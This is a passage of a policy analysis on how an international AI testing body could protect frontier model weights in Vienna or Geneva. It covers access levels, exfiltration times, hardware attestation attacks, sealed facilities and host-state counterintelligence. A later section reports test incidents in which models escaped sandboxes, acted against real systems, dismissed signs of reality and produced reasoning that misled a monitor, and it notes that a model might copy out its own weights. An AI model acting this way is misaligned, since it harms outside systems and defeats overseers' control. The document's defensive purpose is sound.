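The organisations in the table were also fairly easy to attack from abroad. By the American account, GRU teams travelled when remote hacking was not enough, as they did to Lausanne and The Hague. A testing body that kept model weights on a network with no internet connection would shut out most of the attackers described here. The rest would have to recruit an employee, tamper with an equipment delivery or attack from a car parked outside, so the host country's counterintelligence would matter much more than it did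 for the UN or the Red Cross.

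## What a test with access to model weights exposes

Testers can learn more about an AI model if their tools work directly on its weights. They usually don't need their own copy of the weights to do this, and a copy is the most damaging thing a test site could lose. The risk from a host state's weak counterintelligence therefore depends largely on whether a copy is on its territory.

### Levels of access

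Outside testers usually have black-box access, which means they can ask a model questions and study its answers. With grey-box access they also see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out which testing techniques each level allows. It also describes "de facto" white-box access, in which testers can run any procedure on the weights but cannot copy them.

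The table follows their scheme but gives a separate row to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Some developers already offer fine-tuning by itself.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Send inputs and read the answers | Failures that the right question brings out |
| Richer outputs and internal activity | Also read probabilities and some activations | Weak spots that the answers alone don't reveal |
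| Fine-tuning | Also train the model further | Abilities that safety training has suppressed |
| Any procedure, but no copying | Also compute attacks from the weights and study the model's inner workings | Failures that would hardly turn up by asking, and sometimes their causes |
| A full copy | Also take the files away | In principle, nothing further |

Questioning a model can show that a failure exists but not that it is absent, because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. Testers could compare its answers to thousands of questions, but with access to its activations they could also check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, it can hardly be adjusting its answers to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that these methods were still imperfect in 2024.

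Software with access to the weights can also calculate which small change to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and repeat this until the model produces one. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models were first developed this way on models with published weights. Fine-tuning can reveal even more, because training on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety measures. A fine-tuning test gives a fair idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights.

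*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the case for black-box access, the lowest level. It treats this access as the minimum for a useful audit, and points out that black-box tests reflect how the system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. If customers can reach a model only through a website, a regulator may learn most of what it needs by questioning the model. Questioning is much less useful for finding out whether the model is concealing an ability, or what would happen if it were stolen.

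### What testers get today

Most outside testing is still done at the lowest level of access and takes days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

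Government institutes sometimes get deeper access. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards using "helpful-only" versions of its models, which do not refuse requests, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The Decoder reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

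NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that its agreements support testing in classified environments. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the developer may have to install the model, including its weights, on government machines. NIST does not describe the arrangement, and none of these accounts mentions either institute keeping a copy.

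British testing is voluntary. In July 2026 the government told parliament that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. But in September Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before launch, although similar American organisations had it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the Financial Times.

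Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code, but that provision doesn't mention weights. A developer would probably argue that letting evaluators use the weights on its own servers is enough.

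Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and suggest white-box access for models whose capabilities have increased sharply or whose release depends on the test result. If regulators adopt this suggestion, more tests will involve weights.

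### Using the weights without holding them

In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, full white-box access differs from de facto access only in letting testers copy the weights. Every kind of attack, interpretation and fine-tuning they list can be done on the developer's own machine, as long as it runs the testers' code.

The interface needs careful design, though. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND (2024), warns that a tester could obtain all the weights by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns one chosen weight. Some calculations on the weights can also reveal them indirectly. Popular software for studying a model's internals would need changes because it is designed for full access to the weights. In 2024, Casper and colleagues considered the design of a comprehensive, flexible and secure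 interface an unsolved problem.

A testing body might still want its own copy to preserve its independence. A developer that runs the machines could watch the tests, quietly substitute another model or end access halfway. Charnock and colleagues add that repeating an evaluation later requires stable access to the same model, which a developer may have replaced by then. A copy addresses only some of these reasonable concerns. The developer could still send the wrong model or refuse to send one, as Anthropic reportedly did with AISI.

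### Why weights are unlike most secrets

A thief needs only one copy of the weights to avoid the cost of training the model. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs suitable chips and the model's architecture, but might infer the architecture from the weights.

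Someone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards quickly and cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute notes of models whose weights are public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival state with stolen weights could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage.

The developer may not notice the theft, because the original model still works as before. A government can change its negotiating position after learning that a spy has copied it, but a developer can't change what a stolen model is able to do. Although the copy loses commercial value as better models appear, an ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may remain dangerous for much longer.

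According to RAND, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had been sending its weights to approved researchers when they appeared online in 2023. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks apparently came from outsiders to whom the developer had given the weights, and a testing body with a copy would be in the same position.

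### What else a test site holds

A test can expose valuable things even if the weights never leave the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of outside testing, including stolen login details and access that continues after the work is over. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators and not government ones, but most of the risks would apply to an international body too.

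A tester's login may open a helpful-only model. Anyone who steals the login can then get help with a cyberattack that the public version would refuse to give. This is much less serious than losing the weights, because the developer can block the account as soon as it notices the theft. But there is no standard procedure for withdrawing access, and evaluators who no longer need it may keep it indefinitely, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. If someone steals a login that the evaluator no longer uses, the theft is likely to go unnoticed.

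The test questions can be dangerous too. To find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon, testers need questions on the difficult steps and a key with the right answers. A leaked key could help someone build such a weapon. A developer that got hold of the questions could train its model to do well on them, which would make the test worthless.

Unpublished findings are valuable to attackers until the developer acts on them. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, and CAISI found two in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session under certain conditions. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed those two within one business day. Before that, anyone with a copy of CAISI's notes could have used them as a guide to attacking the product.

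The staff also pick up know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a technique for improving models, unlike the weights, can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. The more a developer tells testers about how it built the model, the more an intelligence officer could learn by talking to one of them.

### How long copying takes

Weights are large, which is the defender's main advantage. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

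A thief can halve the size of the file by rounding each weight to four bits, and RAND notes that models still work decently after this. Many models also consist of separate parts called experts, and RAND thinks even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the rounded model is 125 gigabytes.

| Outbound speed | Full model, 1 terabyte | Rounded to four bits, 500 gigabytes | A quarter of that, 125 gigabytes |
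|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years | 36 years |

An office with a fast fibre connection could lose the whole model in an evening. If the connection were limited to 1 megabit per second, security staff would have about three months to notice someone copying out the full model, but less than two weeks for the smallest version. The limit would slow the theft but not prevent it, so it would be useful only if someone were monitoring the traffic.

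The last row is RAND's example of an output limit for researchers who run their own code on the weights. It would let them send out roughly 200 pages of plain text an hour, which is plenty for written results but too little for records of the model's internal activity. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations in each produces about 2 megabytes of such data per word, at two bytes per number. Sending out the record of a single word would take five hours, so testers would have to analyse the data on site and send out only their conclusions.

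The number of users also matters. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could get a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. One dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to take a terabyte. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months to take a terabyte and about ten weeks to take the 125-gigabyte version.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about these limits. Some found them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The concern about legitimate work is weaker for a testing body than for a company that serves millions of customers, because the body has much less data to send out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a different method with the same goal, meant to make covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

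A limit on network traffic doesn't prevent copying to a portable drive. A fast drive writes about a gigabyte per second, so the technician could copy the whole model in under 20 minutes and carry it out in a pocket. Preventing this takes machines without working USB ports, a ban on personal devices, and searches at the door.

### Five security levels

The RAND report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, and defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop.

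| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted when they travel |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few people with access, and interfaces that make copying hard |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, no phones or laptops nearby |
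| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels. Their opinions on the top two ranged from believing that level 3 would stop anyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. The levels are therefore a rough guide, but an organization that expects the intelligence services stationed in Vienna or Geneva to target it would need at least level 4, and level 5 if it held a model that a major power badly wanted.

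A test that gives outsiders access to the weights does not fit easily into this scheme. At level 4, third parties may never have access to the weights or the protected machines, and a visiting test team is a third party. The report allows for another organisation to run a model on its own premises, but at level 5 the weights would be kept in sealed hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and considered level 5 impossible at the time.

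In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements for the highest level, which they hope developers can reach by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in "enclaves" on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

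The draft leaves open whether a private organisation can vet its staff well enough without a government's help. An international body would find this harder than a company in one country, because its staff come from many states and it may not want any one state to decide whom it can hire. Thiergart and colleagues also caution that limiting how much data can leave works only if the model is much larger than the test results. In most tests, the model would be much larger.

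### Which routes depend on the host state

RAND's report lists 38 ways of stealing weights, grouped into nine categories. The last column of the table is a judgement about Vienna and Geneva and does not come from that report.

| Category | Number of routes | How much the host state matters |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Little |
| Stealing or guessing login details | 4 | Little |
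| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Little |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Little |
| Attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers | 5 | Little |
| Tampering with suppliers' products and services | 3 | Somewhat, through vetting of local firms |
| Eavesdropping, leaked signals and reaching isolated networks | 3 | A good deal |
| Physical entry | 7 | A great deal |
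| Recruiting, threatening or planting people | 5 | A great deal |

The host matters a good deal or more for 15 of the 38 routes. The count doesn't measure how likely each route is, so it doesn't mean that the host accounts for 40% of the risk. If the weights are on a machine connected to the internet, a foreign service will probably try hacking first, which it can do from home. Isolating the machine makes most of the remote routes much harder and leaves the attacker with the routes in the bottom three rows, where the host matters most.

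Insiders are the clearest example, and the experts broadly agreed that they were a significant source of risk. A recruiter can hide their link to a foreign state by inventing an employer and a purpose to suit the target. Someone who joined a testing body because they care about AI safety might refuse to help a spy, but agree to help a supposed campaigner who says a developer is hiding a dangerous result. The host can warn staff about such approaches and watch known intelligence officers, and the testing body can ensure that no one person can copy the weights.

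Spies can gain physical access by breaking in, posing as cleaners or tampering with a laptop in a hotel room. The police are less of a deterrent to an agent with diplomatic immunity, who risks little more than expulsion, than to a burglar. Someone nearby can also pick up the electrical or radio signals that computers give off. Many experts think this method is too slow for copying the weights, but it can be enough to steal a decryption key. Anyone who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could use the key to read it. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000.

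The host state can also take the weights. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker working in secret, but warns that organisations will have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. The Austrian police raid on the BVT in 2018 showed how quickly searchers could carry off other states' secrets under a warrant that a court later found unlawful, though the raid had nothing to do with that kind of espionage. The headquarters agreement that protects an international body's premises might not cover a rented data centre.

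Attackers can still hack an isolated site remotely or tamper with its supplies. They can infect a USB drive that staff use to bring in data, or a component before it leaves the factory. Isolation can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that isolated classified networks had about 300 unintended outside contacts a year.

AI tests have had the same problem. According to eWeek, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a weakness in an outside service because of a misconfiguration during tests by the security firm Irregular. Thiergart and colleagues count the model itself as a possible insider, since it might try to copy out its own weights. Testing in a country with stronger counterintelligence would do little to reduce these risks.

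### The developer's own premises

Leaving the weights where they are, instead of taking them to a test site, isn't perfectly safe either. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer suspected of planting a recording device in a conference room, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found the device in one of its San Francisco offices around 30 September. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

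Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

Both cases are consistent with weights being harder to steal than conversations or customer records. A recorder in a meeting room cannot pick up a terabyte of numbers, and the systems that hold customer records need not be connected to those that hold the weights. But neither case is evidence that developers' weights are safe from a determined state, since a successful theft might never become known.

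A copy of the weights in Vienna or Geneva would add to the existing risk of theft, because the developer would still have its own copies and a thief could choose whichever site was easier to steal from. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route.

The extra risk could still be small. A large developer has thousands of employees and has to keep its models running for customers at all times, while a test site could give a dozen people access for a month and then erase the weights. But the site's security would have to be good from the first day, and someone would have to check that the staff had erased every copy.

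## Ways to run such a test in a weakly protected city

An international testing body could be based in Vienna or Geneva without keeping model weights there. Its testers could connect to the developer's machines from the city, or travel to the developer. If the weights were brought to the city, the model could run on confidential computing hardware, which is meant to stop a machine's operator from reading the data on it, or in a sealed facility with no outside connection.

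| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What a thief in the city could get | Whom the developer must trust | Whom the testers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote connection | With the developer | Logins, test questions, findings | The testers | The developer, to run the right model and leave the questions alone |
| Visit to the developer | With the developer | Plans before the trip, findings after it | The visitors | The developer and the country it is in |
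| Confidential computing in the city | On a protected machine in the city | The same, plus the weights if the protection fails | The chip makers and whoever guards the machine | The chip makers, and any code they cannot read |
| Sealed facility | In the city | Everything | The body, its guards and the host state | The developer, to bring the right model |

### Connecting from the city

The developer loads the model on its own machines and opens an interface that runs the testers' code there. The testers log in from dedicated workstations in Vienna, send their code, and receive results up to an agreed size. When the test ends, the developer closes their accounts.

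A well-designed interface lets testers do nearly everything they could do with a copy of the model, including fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues rate access that allows changes to a model's internals as the riskiest kind, because someone who misuses it can remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour that persists. The developer can limit this risk by letting testers change only a separate copy on its own machines and deleting that copy afterwards. Hurel and colleagues also make the developer responsible for logins that expire automatically and environments that block exports, while the developer and testers share responsibility for screening staff and reviewing the logs.

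A foreign intelligence service in Vienna can still befriend the technician, break into a flat or tamper with a laptop, but it would gain less by doing so. The developer can cancel a stolen login, so even a late warning from the host would be useful.

The main drawback is less independence, because the developer can read every test question sent through an ordinary interface. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) describes this as a conflict between two parties that each have something to keep secret.

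### Travelling to the developer

In this arrangement, the body picks a team and sends its test code ahead for the developer to check. The testers work in a room at the developer's premises, on machines next to the weights, and both sides review the results before anything leaves. IAEA inspectors do something similar when they study sensitive designs at the plant instead of taking them to Vienna.

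The testers can use any method that the developer's machines support and ask its engineers for help when something breaks. They will probably have less time than at home, and the developer's staff can watch what they do. Border officials may search their laptops, so they should travel with empty ones.

Weak counterintelligence in Austria or Switzerland matters little while testers are visiting the developer, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit one of them before the trip. Suppose an intelligence officer recruits a tester in Vienna some months before the tester flies to California. The developer would then have a spy in its building, and the early meetings, which offered the best chance of detecting the recruitment, would have taken place in a city where the domestic service was watching dozens of other people. The developer should treat the visitors as it would the employees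 it knows least, never leave one of them alone with the system, and search everybody at the door.

Visits also depend on a second government, since the United States might refuse a visa to a Chinese tester and China might refuse one to an American. If the body tested models from both countries, it might need two teams, which would make it harder to show that it had applied the same standard to both countries' models.

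### How confidential computing works

An ordinary computer has to trust its operator, because an administrator can read whatever is in its memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a special processor gets around this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that vouches for it.
2. When the protected area, called an enclave, starts up, the chip creates a new key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it.
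3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The developer and the testers each compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. Only if it matches does the developer send the weights and the testers their questions.
5. Both sides approve the code, the enclave runs it and releases the agreed results, and then it shuts down.

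Google has tried this with a real product. In August 2026 it announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Google could not see the questions, and the testers could not see the weights. The testers, the American non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, both used questions they had kept from Google. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material, the old model GPT-2 and part of a published set of biology questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

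The pilot worked, but the testers still had to rely heavily on Google. Google kept some of its code for running the model secret, so outsiders could not check all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google supplied both the model and the machine, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the platform in spring 2025, but Google commissioned the review (NCC Group, *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*). A testing body could reduce this dependence by having someone other than the model's developer run the machine and check the attestation.

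Attestation can also help guard against a developer sending the wrong model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a certificate that ties a test result to the fingerprints of the model and the test code. Anyone could later check whether a file was the one the body had tested. They would still need a way to find out whether the developer's customers were getting that file.

### What it costs, and what testers lose

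The protection doesn't slow the machine down much if it is set up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with and without it on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Answering questions took about 1–3% longer with good settings and 30–40% longer with poor ones, and training took 10–13% longer. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai and assumed the protection was secure, so their results show that the method is fast enough to use but not whether it is safe.

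Each of those chips has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the server has about 1.46 terabytes. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit, with some room left for its working data. Larger models need several protected machines connected by encrypted links. Trask and colleagues name that setup as their next step, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure it.

Testers can in principle run any kind of test in an enclave, but each side has to approve the other's code. In the pilot, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. A fixed list of questions needs only one approval, but a researcher exploring a model's inner workings might rewrite the code twenty times in a day, and waiting for the developer each time would make the work very slow. To avoid this, the two sides could agree in advance on a set of permitted operations and let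 the researcher combine them freely.

### Attacks on the hardware

On Nvidia's chips, confidential computing leaves the weights unencrypted in the graphics processor's own memory, where only access rules protect them (*CloakLM*, 2026). The graphics processor also relies on an Intel or AMD processor to confirm that the rest of the machine can be trusted (*When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026). A flaw in that processor can therefore undermine the protection of the whole system. Combining the two kinds of chip gives attackers more places to try (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

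Researchers have found such flaws repeatedly. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe the most relevant attack in *TEE.fail*. They built a device for under $1,000 that monitors the traffic between a processor and its memory, and used it to extract the key that an up-to-date Intel machine uses for attestation. They could then make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one, including in Nvidia's checks. The attacker needs physical access to a machine and control of its operating system. SecurityWeek reports that two similar attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

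Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing chips with an update.

Another attack uses only software. Shen and Qin (2026) showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that it lets someone who controls a server with the first generation of AMD's current protection forge the server's attestations. A testing body can avoid this problem by refusing those processors, but it cannot know which flaw researchers or an intelligence service will find next.

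A forged attestation can trick a developer into sending the weights to a computer that a thief can read, in the belief that they are going into an enclave. Chuang and colleagues describe a remedy that some operators are adopting, which is to accept only listed processors known to be in a secure place. The testing body would then need guards at that place, vetted cleaners and technicians, and a host country whose security service notices when someone takes an interest in the building.

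Confidential computing is therefore good protection against a curious administrator, but much weaker against a spy who can spend an hour with the machine. The risk from such a spy is greater where counterintelligence is poor. A body in Vienna that wants the benefits of an enclave would do better to put the machine in a well-guarded data centre in another country and connect to it remotely, since the method doesn't require the machine to be near the testers.

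### A sealed facility

Some governments might insist that neither the developer nor a cloud company run the machines. The body would then need its own room with no outside network connection, no phones, and walls that block radio signals.

The developer encrypts the weights and sends them on a drive with two couriers. It sends the key separately, only after the drive has arrived with its seals intact. Representatives of both sides load the model. The testers work in pairs, and another person reads every result before it leaves the room. At the end, both sides watch as staff wipe the machines and destroy the drives.

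This arrangement gives testers the most freedom. They can run any experiment, keep their questions secret, and continue after the developer wants them to stop. But the developer has to trust the body's employees, the guards, the firm that installed the air conditioning and the host state. The model could be lost to a recruited technician, a bribed contractor, a police search or a customs officer who wants to open the drive. A small international body would struggle to reach RAND's two highest security levels.

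With an enclave inside the sealed room, a thief would have to get into the room and also defeat the hardware, and even a dishonest administrator could not simply copy the files. The enclave would bring back some of the code approvals that the sealed room was supposed to avoid, but the extra protection seems worth it for a very capable model.

### What a second site adds to the risk

The figures in this estimate are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing a model from its developer, and a second site holding a copy all year adds an independent 2% chance. The chance that both sites stay safe is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, so the chance of at least one theft is 6.9%.

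If the copy stays at the second site for only two weeks, and the risk is the same every day, that site's risk falls to about 0.08% and the total is about 5.07%. On these numbers, a short test seems to add almost no risk.

The assumption of a steady rate fits a burglar who tries doors at random better than an intelligence service that knows the dates. The service can spend months recruiting a technician and studying the building, then act during the two weeks. The hackers who infected hotels before the Iran nuclear talks also prepared in advance. If a service put a year's worth of effort into the two weeks, the site's risk would return to 2% and the total to 6.9%, the same as if the copy had stayed all year.

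| Assumption about the second site | Chance of theft there | Total, with 5% at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No second site | 0% | 5% |
| Two weeks, steady rate | 0.08% | 5.07% |
| Two weeks, a year's effort | 2% | 6.9% |
| Ten such tests in a year, each drawing a year's effort | 18% | 22% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since an intelligence service has limited staff and would save them for the model it most wanted. But the row shows that frequent short tests could be worse than keeping one permanent copy in a well-guarded room.

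The two risks may also not be independent. Notes stolen from the test site could help someone break into the developer, which would push the developer's risk above 5%. But a thief who would otherwise have attacked the developer might attack the test site instead, so the two risks would partly overlap.

The testing body can bring the real risk closer to the steady rate by keeping its test dates secret and guarding the site all year. It could also hold decoy tests, with the same couriers and guards but a drive full of worthless numbers. Decoys would be expensive, but an intelligence service that had spent months preparing might then expose its technician without getting anything useful.

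### What the body can do and what it needs from the host

A testing body can supply much of its own protection:

- It can vet applicants by checking their past jobs, debts and outside interests, and repeat the check during employment.
- It can require two people, preferably from different countries, for any action that touches the weights.
- It can sweep the rooms for microphones and unknown devices before each test and after every visit by a contractor.
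- It can limit how much data leaves the machines, using hardware that an administrator cannot reconfigure.
- It can number every drive, count them daily, and shred them at the end in front of the developer.

Shredding the drives matters because deleting files from a modern drive often leaves traces in spare areas of its memory. Counting the drives daily would also reveal if one were missing.

These measures work best against a careless or greedy employee acting alone. They are weaker against a patient foreign intelligence service, because the body running the test cannot monitor what happens outside its premises. It can dismiss a technician, but it cannot search the technician's flat or discover on its own that the friendly consultant at lunch is a known intelligence officer. Only the host state can prosecute or expel people, and in practice most warnings also come from the host state.

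Employees of international organisations usually have immunity for their official acts, and a technician who copied weights at work might claim it. The headquarters agreement should also commit the body to waive immunity quickly in such a case. Otherwise, even with a good law, an honest security service and a full confession, the host could have to wait for a committee to approve the waiver before it could prosecute.

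If testers connect remotely, the testing body mainly needs the host country to warn it in time to close an account. It needs all the help the host can offer if the weights are kept in a sealed room in Vienna.

### Keeping the model inside

A test site has to contain the model as well as keep thieves out. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

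Nobody noticed the incidents at the time; Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests, and the fourth, which dated from January, only in August. It believes none would have happened if the partner had isolated the tests as intended. It also faulted the models, which tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real and carried on despite the possible harm. In the most serious case, the model's stated reasoning would have led one of Anthropic's monitoring systems to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic also tried monitors that watch a model's actions as they happen and can block them, and these reliably caught the behaviour in the same cases.

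Britain's AISI had a similar problem with a connection it had opened on purpose. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), models took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. Its security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped everything within about an hour, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The institute now requires a specific reason for any internet access and is adding monitoring designed for the tests.

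A well-configured boundary can fail too. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In April, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent, without leaving one of its closed environments, had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a person running it and a timeline of some of its research. A foreign service would want that information.

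A body in Vienna or Geneva should check the cables rather than rely on the instructions. Before each test, someone who did not build the environment should try to reach the outside from within it. Staff should be able to cut the power without asking permission, and the monitoring should run on separate equipment that the model cannot reach.

The model or a thief could also copy the weights out through the same hole. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In that time, a fast office connection could transfer a one-terabyte model several times.

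An international organisation normally has immunity from local courts, so if a model escaped and damaged a hospital's computers in Graz, the hospital might have nobody to sue. Austria could reasonably ask the organisation to report any escape within an hour, carry insurance, and accept arbitration of claims for damage. A host worried about such accidents will be less willing to promise that its police will stay off the organisation's premises.

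### Would another city be better?

The Hague, Brussels, London and Singapore are plausible alternatives. The table uses the same criteria for them as for Vienna and Geneva. The judgements about partner warnings are inferences.

| City | Law | Record with foreign spies | Warnings from partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague | Since May 2025, covers some harmful acts for a foreign state even without state secrets | Stopped the Russian team outside the OPCW in 2018 | Good, judging by that case |
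| Brussels | A body would need local advice | A reputation much like Vienna's | Probably good, as the seat of NATO |
| London | Covers helping a foreign intelligence service with activities in Britain, without proof of harm to Britain | Convicted several members of a Bulgarian spy ring in 2025 | Very good |
| Singapore | The main spying offence requires a purpose harmful to Singapore | Little public evidence | Unclear |

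London looks strongest on these points, and it has relevant expertise. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint research programme between the technology ministry, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on protecting weights without making systems too slow to use. According to CEPA, a think tank, AISI was the only non-American organisation that Anthropic let judge the safety of its Claude Mythos model, which Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release. But a developer can still decline to cooperate, even when a tester has good security and a good record. Anthropic withheld the successor, Mythos 5.1, which caused concern in the British government, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

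The Hague has the best record of protecting an international organisation from spies who are physically present, though not from hackers. Brussels would offer warnings from allies but, like Vienna, it has many diplomats. Singapore's institute has hands-on experience from the Google pilot, and the city belongs to no formal military alliance. However, its spying offence might not cover the theft of a foreign company's model, a gap like Austria's.

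The serious objection to testing in an allied capital is that a rival power may not accept it, and a body that only one side trusts will test only that side's models, however well it guards them. A Chinese developer that sent weights to London would have to trust British intelligence, which works closely with the American services. British policy would add to the developer's suspicion. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said in April that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

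This objection has limits. Russia and China both belong to the OPCW, which is based in a NATO country and holds confidential information about their chemical industries. The reported American interception of the IAEA director's calls and the history of Crypto AG suggest that neutral ground has not kept Western intelligence services away. A rival power would be unwise to send the weights of its best models to Geneva just because Switzerland is neutral.

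The objection is also much stronger if a shared facility holds the models' weights. If the weights stay with the developer, a Chinese model stays in China and an American one in the United States, wherever the body has its offices. The members could then choose a city that everyone accepts and worry less about how well its police can stop spies. Only a shared facility that holds the weights needs a host that is both good at stopping spies and acceptable to every major power, and no city in this comparison clearly qualifies.

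### Conditions for a host

A body negotiating with Austria, Switzerland or another country has the most influence before it signs. It could ask for the following, with a check for each promise:

| What the host promises | How the body could check |
|---|---|
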